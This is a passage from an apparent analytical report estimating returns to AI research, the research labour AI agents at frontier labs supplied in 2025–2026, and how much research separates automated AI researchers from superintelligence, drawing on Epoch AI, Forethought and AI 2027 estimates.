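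Fast progress does not imply a high r. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their r is more than twice as high because few people joined the field. The figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 9% a year for SAT solvers and by almost 90% a year for computer vision.

The 90% figure is suspiciously high. It covers only papers that the database classifies under both computer vision and deep learning, and very few papers combined the two in 2012. Many of the new authors had presumably worked on computer vision for years and then switched to deep learning, which doesn't increase the total amount of research. If research effort actually grew half as fast, r would be about twice as high.

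In estimates published through Epoch AI in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted papers instead of authors, which gives more weight to researchers who publish more. They got 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). The language model estimate is the most relevant to take-off because the first automated researchers will probably be language models. It is also one of the few estimates whose whole range is above 1.

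Chan and colleagues use these results as their main evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

The agreement between the two estimates for computer vision, 1.4 and 1.26, is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same database of publications and Ho worked on both. No independent group has yet measured r for AI with different data.

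### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

In Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They start with the results of Erdil and colleagues and add an estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which would put r at 4. They warn that this figure depends on questionable assumptions.

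Eth and Davidson also think the estimates for AI leave out much of the progress, namely improvements made after a model's main training and entirely new abilities. Each of these could double r. But researchers made all this progress while compute was growing fast, so for a world in which compute stops growing, they lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, quantifies these considerations by adjusting the estimate for computer vision five times.

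| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limits, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

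Only the first number is estimated from data on research effort. The upward adjustments almost triple it and the downward ones more than undo the increase, so the result depends on several rough judgements. For example, the first adjustment doubles r because small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 and leaving the other steps unchanged would give a final value of about 1.0, which is the threshold.

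Davidson and Houlden give a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is simply a third of their central value to three times it. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. This is a reasonable summary of their judgement but not a measurement, because it follows almost entirely from the range they chose. About 58% of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

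All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli's model instead separates efficiency at tasks AI has mastered from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. A software intelligence explosion has to meet a condition for each:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R > 1

capability returns = g_C / ((1 − σ) · g_R) > 1

g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research input, and g_C is how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, describes how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When σ is 0, it cannot do so at all, and the capability condition is hardest to meet. Both conditions have g_R in the denominator, so a mistake about the number of researchers affects both.

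Tadepalli objects that many weak researchers cannot replace one Alec Radford, but this objection still partly applies to his own model. If an AI system does a task better for the same cost, he counts this as higher efficiency, so many mediocre attempts at a task can still equal an excellent one. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

He estimates efficiency growth at 92% a year, a weighted average of four measurements expressed as continuous rates. Half the weight goes to the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions (117%). The other half is split equally between language model training (99%), computer vision (92%) and a much lower estimate of 9%.

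Research input, measured by staff numbers at frontier labs, has grown 86% a year since late 2022. Dividing Tadepalli's average for efficiency growth, 0.92, by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. At these rates, software efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and lab staff every 9.7 months. If efficiency growth were 7% lower, the returns would be below 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.

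These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The condition therefore seems easier to meet than the efficiency condition, but the 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took humans more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted his curve to all tasks longer than an hour, the capability returns would have been about 1.4.

### What the 49% means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs, to see how much the uncertainties matter. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%. The model requires both conditions for an explosion, and both held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the capability condition held.

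Tadepalli does not call the 49% a probability. He chose the range of each input to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. Widening one range would change the percentage without any new evidence. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. The simulations show that the published evidence is compatible with either an explosion or no explosion.

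They also show that, within the ranges he chose, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for the growth of research input. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency would be the most useful evidence.

However, he only lets research input grow at continuous rates between 64% and 115% a year, a range based entirely on data from frontier labs. If research input instead grew by 27% a year, niplav's mid-range assumption for AI researchers worldwide since 2012, both conditions would hold in more than 95% of the simulations. The 11% therefore greatly understates how much it matters whether we count lab staff or the whole field. The growth rate of efficiency still matters more. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with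 the fastest fifth.

### Which researchers belong in the denominator?

The next table keeps Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, a doubling every nine months, and changes only the measure of research effort. The second and fourth rows use the two simplest measures, staff at the labs and researchers worldwide.

| Research input | Doubles about every | r |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff and compute for experiments, combined | 7 months | 0.8 |
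| Lab staff since late 2022 | 10 months | 1.1 |
| Research stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 17 months | 1.8 |
| AI researchers worldwide, growing by 27% a year | 2.9 years | 3.8 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector, growing by 23% a year | 3.3 years | 4.4 |
| Research stock of the whole field | 5.2 years | 6.9 |

The count of researchers should include everyone whose work contributed to the measured improvement, weighted by how much they contributed. Counting only lab staff is therefore too narrow. Most of the efficiency data cover 2012 to 2023, when OpenAI was still small and Anthropic was new or did not exist. Many ideas also came from outside the labs or from other parts of AI. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that language models adopted residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network, from computer vision.

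Research outside the labs has grown more slowly than research inside them, so leaving it out exaggerates the growth of the relevant effort and makes the estimate of r too low. Considering only labour, 1.1 is closer to a lower bound for r than a central estimate.

The worldwide count has the opposite problem, because it includes people who work on robots or medical images and contribute little to language models. Including them distorts the growth rate only if their share of the field changes, and it has changed, since many researchers have moved to language models since 2018. The relevant effort must therefore have grown faster than the field as a whole, so 3.8 is probably too high. However, the 27% is a guess, and slower growth would make r higher.

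The best denominator would be all research on language models. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers on language and deep learning comes closest, and it gives a value of 1.89. Using the research stock of the three largest labs gives nearly the same value, although this may be a coincidence. If labour were the only input to research, the best estimate would be a little below 2, and progress would accelerate after full automation.

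A narrower count can still be useful. Comparing the AI labour with a single lab's own staff can help estimate how much faster that lab would progress in the first weeks after automating its research. A forecast of a longer take-off can also use lab figures, as long as r, the stock and the flow all come from the labs. The worldwide count is better suited to studying the progress of AI as a whole, including the many branches that have little to do with language models.

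### Staff are not the same as researchers

The published growth rates for labs cover all employees, and many recent hires are salespeople. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's hiring plans for 2026, total staff grows by 78% in nine months and research staff by 22%. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, r would be about 1.2 using all staff and 3.5 using researchers alone.

The gap may be smaller, because engineers who build training systems contribute to research even if their job titles don't mention it. But a growing sales force does not contribute to research, so measuring research labour by total staff probably overstates its growth and understates r.

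Automation introduces an error in the other direction. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. If a lab's staff doubles while AI takes over most of the programming, its research labour more than doubles. Headcount was an acceptable measure of labour while AI did little of the work, but an estimate of r based on 2026 headcounts would be too high unless it also counted the AI systems.

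### Compute grew at the same time

A more serious objection is that researchers had more compute every year, so part of the progress credited to them may come from running more and larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 130%. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, the combined research input grew by

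0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85% ≈ 115% a year.

This is why the first row of the table gives an r of only 0.8. Ho and Whitfill point out that the problem would be worse during a software intelligence explosion, because labour would grow while compute stayed fixed. In a simple model where labour contributes a third of the research input, they would have to divide all their estimates of r by three, and even the 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.6.

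Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can learn from small experiments too. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. How much this helps depends on how far extra labour can replace compute, which we can't determine from the growth rates alone.

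Growing compute also affects the efficiency figures. The 9% in Tadepalli's average comes from a study that retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain it accounted for between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger training scales, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. With 9% as the numerator, r would be 0.1 using lab staff and 0.4 using researchers worldwide, so no plausible count of researchers could bring it above 1.

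This is probably too pessimistic. A lab that stopped buying chips would still have its existing ones, and could look for innovations that work well at that large scale. But it would no longer get the additional gains from moving to a larger scale each year. Davidson and Houlden correct for the same problem more mildly, reducing r from 3 to 1.7.

### A test that needs no count of researchers

Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid counting researchers by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research. They use a capability index from Epoch AI, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

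The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. If those 16 points account for the whole increase, each point made engineers about 9% faster. The effect on research as a whole must be smaller still, because labour is only one of its inputs.

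This is compatible with an r of nearly 2, because the test describes today's partly automated research, where humans do many of the tasks, while the other estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to increase as models improve. The test's weakness is that the fourfold figure comes from a survey, and people may misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

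### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill do not think more analysis of the existing data will settle the question. For most areas of AI they have only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they must assume that progress was steady. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have sped it up. They also see no good way to decide which outside research to include. Computer vision papers have helped language models, but many vision papers have nothing to do with language. Nobody knows how much compute academics have used over the years, either.

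Controlled experiments would avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides how much of each input researchers get. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Other experiments could show how much progress comes from better training data, and whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if most progress came from better data.

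The experiments would have limits too. Testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale requires as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. An experiment lasting a few months would also provide little evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find over many doublings, which is the part of r that matters most for a long take-off.

The labs could improve the estimates without running any experiments by publishing more of the data they already have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. With several years of these figures, analysts could use the growth of each input instead of total headcount.

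## How much research labour could AI systems supply?

If a frontier lab used all its inference compute (the compute that runs finished models) for AI agents that carry out multi-step research tasks on their own, the agents could work as many hours as several hundred thousand full-time people, and possibly many more. Agents in 2026 supply far less research than this, because the labs use most of their compute for other things and people still choose the problems and correct the work. In mid-2026, AI probably added the equivalent of one to two researchers for each human researcher at the leading labs.

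### From chips to workers

Most estimates of the future AI workforce use the same calculation:

workers = (inference compute / compute needed per copy) × speed relative to a human.

The division gives the number of copies that can run at once. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers. Copies also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, which multiplies the result by another 4.4.

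Epoch AI did a version of this calculation for OpenAI in October 2025. It measured AI labour in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Counting tokens accounts for both the number of copies and their speed, since ten copies produce as many tokens as one copy running ten times as fast.

OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. These could do roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which would allow 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI checked this against the number of ChatGPT messages, which suggested that OpenAI actually produced about 20 trillion tokens a day, and settled on an estimate of 19 trillion.

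The number of tokens equivalent to a human working day is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. This lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

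An older method divides the lab's compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips would be equivalent to only about 100,000 people. Token counts are a better guide because this method ignores how efficiently the models work, but the gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the compute per worker is.

Epoch AI did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The number applies only to tasks that the models can already do.

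### A calculation for Anthropic in late 2026

Labs rarely disclose which chips they use, but their spending is easier to find out. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that we can use to estimate the cost of an agent. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and published the results in April 2026. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

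| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute spending | $40 billion a year |
| Part used to run models, at OpenAI's 2025 share of 44% | $17.6 billion a year, or $2 million an hour |
| Agents running at once, at $22.50 an hour | 89,000 |
| Full-time workers, if agents work round the clock at human speed | 390,000 |

This is about three times the full-time research workforce of the whole field (133,000) and 74 times that of the three largest labs (5,300). Supplying this much labour would require Anthropic to stop serving customers, which it could not afford to do for long. A tenth of the inference compute would still supply 39,000 workers.

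The result also assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does, but Anthropic gives one example where Claude was faster and another where agents seem to have been slower. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. That is roughly 10 times human speed, which would raise the total to 3.9 million workers. In the safety experiment, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in their 800 hours. If the researchers worked 80 hours between them, they made more than twice as much progress per hour as the agents. The last part of the gap was presumably harder to close than the first, so this comparison somewhat understates the agents' speed.

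Forecasters who expect much faster and cheaper models project far larger AI workforces. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

The cost per hour is even less certain than the speed. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, so Epoch AI's 7 million workers would have cost it roughly 30 cents an hour each, about one eightieth of the $22.50 for Anthropic's agents. Part of the difference is probably due to the type of work, since Epoch AI used figures for short software tasks, whereas a research agent has to keep track of days of earlier results. The $18,000 may also include the cost of the agents' experiments, and a newer model may be larger and more expensive. Because the $22.50 comes from real research, 390,000 is the more cautious estimate,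 but the true number could be many times higher.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. With the same share of these chips, they could run 7 to 51 million agents on frontier models, which again suggests that $22.50 an hour is too high for a large fleet.

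### Earlier estimates, and how fast the supply grows

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the calculation in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a leading lab to have chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100s, an older chip, by 2027. He estimated that they could generate around a trillion tokens an hour, based on a price of about $1 per chip-hour and what OpenAI then charged for GPT-4. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so the chips could do the thinking of about 200 million people, or 100 million if the lab kept half of them for experiments.

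The estimate depends on that last assumption about human thought. At Epoch AI's rate for human thinking, 500 tokens a minute, the estimate would fall from 100 million to 20 million. If AI needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did to do an hour of human work, it would fall to between 0.6 and 6 million. Aschenbrenner also assumed that a model capable of research would cost no more to run than GPT-4. Agents have since improved a lot, partly by using many more tokens per task, so 100 million now looks too high for 2027.

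Eth and Davidson, in the Forethought study, make a vaguer claim that is easier to defend. They argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This requires far fewer copies than a comparison with the whole field would. If we count the 5,300 researchers at the three largest labs as the leading ones, 530,000 automated researchers would be two orders of magnitude more. Anthropic's compute would be nearly enough to run that many at $22.50 an hour, provided that each copy could do the whole job.

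The workforce would also grow without new chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability halves about every six months. This is a compromise between estimates of eight months, which leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, and about four months, which includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. At their rate, the chips that run 390,000 workers today could run 1.6 million equally good ones in a year. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen even faster, by 13-fold a year since 2023, although this also includes savings from hardware.

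Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power rose only 2.6-fold. The leading labs' computing capacity has grown faster than the world total because they could buy or rent a rising share of it. Epoch AI thinks this share may become so large within a few years that the labs' growth will depend on how many chips the world can make.

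In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They conclude from such trends that the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their conclusion covers research of every kind, including medicine, materials and energy, so it is not a direct estimate of the number of AI researchers or the length of a take-off.

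A result of this size does not require 25-fold growth to continue. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century. If progress depends on how many times research effort multiplies, AI research effort would need to grow about 1.5-fold a year to produce the same increase in ten years. But those ten years can only start once AI does about as much research as people do, and the calculation assumes that AI labour can replace human labour throughout science. The need for drug trials and particle accelerators would limit progress in many fields even if the supply of AI labour became almost unlimited.

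### How much work agents do now

Until 2026, nobody outside the labs could compare these projections with actual use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents across the company's whole research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio was below one before June, so it at least tripled in about two and a half months, doubling at least once every seven weeks.

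If OpenAI had about 1,650 researchers, a quarter of its estimated staff in the autumn, its agents together worked about 5,100 days for every day that passed. That is almost as much working time as that of the human researchers at all three leading labs combined. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the real total may be higher.

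A small group of heavy users accounts for much of the activity. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300 per agent-workday, or $38 an hour. This is fairly close to the $22.50 from Anthropic's experiment, since customer prices presumably include a profit.

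Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that researchers' spending on coding agents had recently doubled about once a month. Growth that fast cannot last long. The average of $940 per researcher per working day comes to almost $390 million a year for 1,650 researchers working 250 days each. If spending kept doubling monthly from mid-August, seven doublings would bring it to about $50 billion a year by March 2027, more than Anthropic now spends on all its compute.

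OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. The intern supplies labour only when someone else defines the task, so it falls well short of the automated researcher in the take-off models.

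Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads". In September, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's figure of 26 percent in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this measure, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute as three things the public should be able to track. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures too.

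A share of the work is more informative than runtime, because an agent can run all night without finishing anything, but it is still hard to convert into labour. Suppose the 26% used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. The same people could then do 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much research. The gain would be smaller if they still spend time checking Claude's work, and larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%. Claude may also do some work that people would not have done without it. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four person-years would exaggerate its value.

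### Why an agent's workday is not a researcher's workday

An agent's runtime includes the hours it spends on failed attempts, and a successful result may still depend on human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The published figures don't distinguish an intervention that took a minute from one that took an afternoon.

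The kind of work agents do also matters. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research tasks that Epoch AI proposed in June. The list divides AI research into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, including much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

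That low share does not prove that agents plan badly. A decision to abandon a project can be written in a few words, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the text even if AI did all of it. However, OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. These decisions determine how valuable the rest of the work is.

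Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended engineering tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Claude is also far better than people at some narrow research tasks. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals.

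This gap may be closing. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and an AI judge may favour answers like its own.

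AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most tests of research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. It bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, which is little evidence for such a general claim. But its objection to narrow tasks also applies to Anthropic's safety experiment. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents achieved an excellent score in the 800 hours, but it is unclear how much useful research they did.

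### Discounting for quality

The best way to value an agent's workday is to compare how much research people get done with and without agents. Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with agents. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In an earlier trial by METR, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

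Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. Research also involves reading, thinking and discussion, so Kwa treats coding as one of two inputs. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and their code output rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, their research output rises by

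U = M^β.

(This β has nothing to do with idea difficulty.) With half their time on code, U is √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa shows that the result hardly changes if this is easier or harder than he assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the time they save raises U to 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, are only about five times as fast at it, and U is 2.9.

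The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on code, which Kwa sets at half because most people he asked found that reasonable. A share of 30% would give 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

Kwa then considers whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, though with large uncertainty. Correcting for this as well lowers U to around 2. People also ask agents for things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's overall estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

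If each researcher does 2.5 times as much work with AI, AI adds 1.5 researcher-equivalents per person. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for each human workday. If the productivity gain was similar there, an agent's workday was worth about half a researcher's, or about a third if researchers did only twice as much work (U = 2). The productivity gain and the agent workdays were measured at different companies and in different months, so this is only a rough guide. It is also an average, and the tenth agent someone starts in a day is probably worth less than the first.

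If AI made researchers at all three leading labs 2.5 times as productive, it would already be supplying the equivalent of about 8,000 researchers, more than the 5,300 human researchers there. Progress would speed up by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs compute for experiments.

When agents depend on people for part of the work, each agent contributes less as their number grows, so halving the 390,000 potential workers would not give the effective workforce. The next table extends Kwa's formula to Anthropic, with about 1,325 researchers (a quarter of its staff) and 295 agent workers for each of them. It shows how many times more research the company would do with these agents than without them.

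| Value of an agent's workday, compared with a researcher's | Agents can do all the work | 90% of the work | Half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 295 | 231 | 34 |
| Half | 148 | 124 | 24 |
| One tenth | 30 | 29 | 11 |

In the top right-hand case, the agents do half the work with 590 times as much labour as people used to spend on it, and the researchers have twice as much time for the other half. The square root of 590 × 2 is about 34.

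If agents can do all the work, cutting their value to a tenth cuts output to a tenth. If they can do only half of it, the same cut reduces output to about a third, because human labour is the scarcer input. The share of the work that agents can do therefore matters at least as much as their quality. Even the figure of 34 may be too high. With the lowest degree of substitution that Kwa considers plausible, agents that could do only half the work would make the company at most four times as productive, however many it ran.

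## How much research separates automated researchers from superintelligence?

Estimates of the research needed to get from automated researchers to superintelligence range from less than 30 person-years to several million. The length of a take-off depends on this amount as much as on the speed of the research. At a constant 100,000 researcher-equivalents, 30 person-years of work would take less than three hours, and 3 million would take 30 years.

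Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every estimate of how much research separates automated researchers from one is a judgement. Some forecasters give their estimate in person-years. Others estimate how long a lab's human staff would take to do the research without help from AI, or how many years it would take at the recent rate of progress.

### The distances in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario describes a fictional lab, OpenBrain, whose AI overtakes its best coders in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the progress between those two points into three gaps. For each gap, they estimate how many years OpenBrain's human researchers would need to cross it without AI or extra compute. They also estimate a speed-up, which is how many times faster the lab's software improves with AI than without it.

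| Gap | Human-only years (median) | 80% range | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

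A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, so it is an automated researcher in the sense used here. About 114 of the 118 human-only years therefore come after full automation. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the lead that the lab's best researcher has over its median one. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every kind of cognitive work.

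The middle gap shows how decades of human work shrink to months. At a constant 25 times human speed, 19 years of work would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, the gap takes

(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years.

The 19 years depend on how much research people have already done. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this stock of research in years of work at 2025 staffing. They assume that the stock is 10 years when AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher and that matching the best one takes 5 more, so the stock grows 1.5-fold. The next gap is twice as large by definition, and they assume that each doubling of the stock improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The stock must therefore grow 2.25-fold (1.5²), from 15 years to about 34.

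They call the starting figure of 10 a quick estimate. The counts in earlier sections suggest that by early 2027 the whole field will have done about nine times as much work as it did in 2025, but the three largest labs only about five times as much as they did. If the starting stock were 5 years instead of 10, the gap would be 30 human-only years instead of 19, because the same 5 years of work would double the stock.

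This change is small compared with the other uncertainties. Three outside forecasters put the middle gap at 11.5 years. The range for the last gap, from 2.4 years to a million years, is too wide to be of much use, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think its upper end is probably too high.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland called the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a newer version, which predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. It simulates the growth of the research stock since the 2010s and gives a large role to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires the research stock to grow by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and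 raises research taste by M orders of magnitude. In a simplified version with fixed compute, progress accelerates if M is greater than β.

Hardly anyone has studied how fast AI's research taste improves, so M is mostly a guess. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence has risen from one year to two, and his 80th percentile is about ten years. The median rose partly because the starting milestone is now easier to reach. The AI only has to replace the human coders, whereas before it had to far outperform them.

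### A million person-years in one month

In October 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 330,000 copies of its AI researcher at 57 times human speed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, pointed out in an online exchange with Lifland in 2025 how much research this is:

330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years.

If the central estimate of a million person-years is right, the lab would do more research in one month than the whole field did between 1956 and 2025. That figure is also close to niplav's mean estimates. Byrnes compared the total effort to 100 top researchers working for tens of thousands of years, and asked what they would be doing every day.

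Lifland replied that the answer depends on how much copies lose by working in parallel. The 330,000 copies might speed up a 100-person team only 50-fold, instead of the 3,300-fold they would if working in parallel lost nothing. The month would then be worth 50 × 57 / 12, or about 240 years of that team's work, which Lifland rounded to 250. The copies would also have only a month's compute for experiments. He imagined them putting enormous effort into choosing and interpreting each experiment, and into theoretical projects that often lead nowhere.

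The 50 was only an illustration. It corresponds to a duplication parameter λ of about 0.48 in the growth model, because 3,300^0.48 is roughly 50. But human researchers duplicate work too, and Lifland's discount matters much less when it also applies to them. With the same λ, today's 133,000 full-time researchers are worth only about 32 teams of 100, and the field's entire history comes to about 500 years of one team's work, assuming steady growth. The automated researchers' month of work would then equal about half of all past AI research, compared with 1.6 times all of it without the discount.

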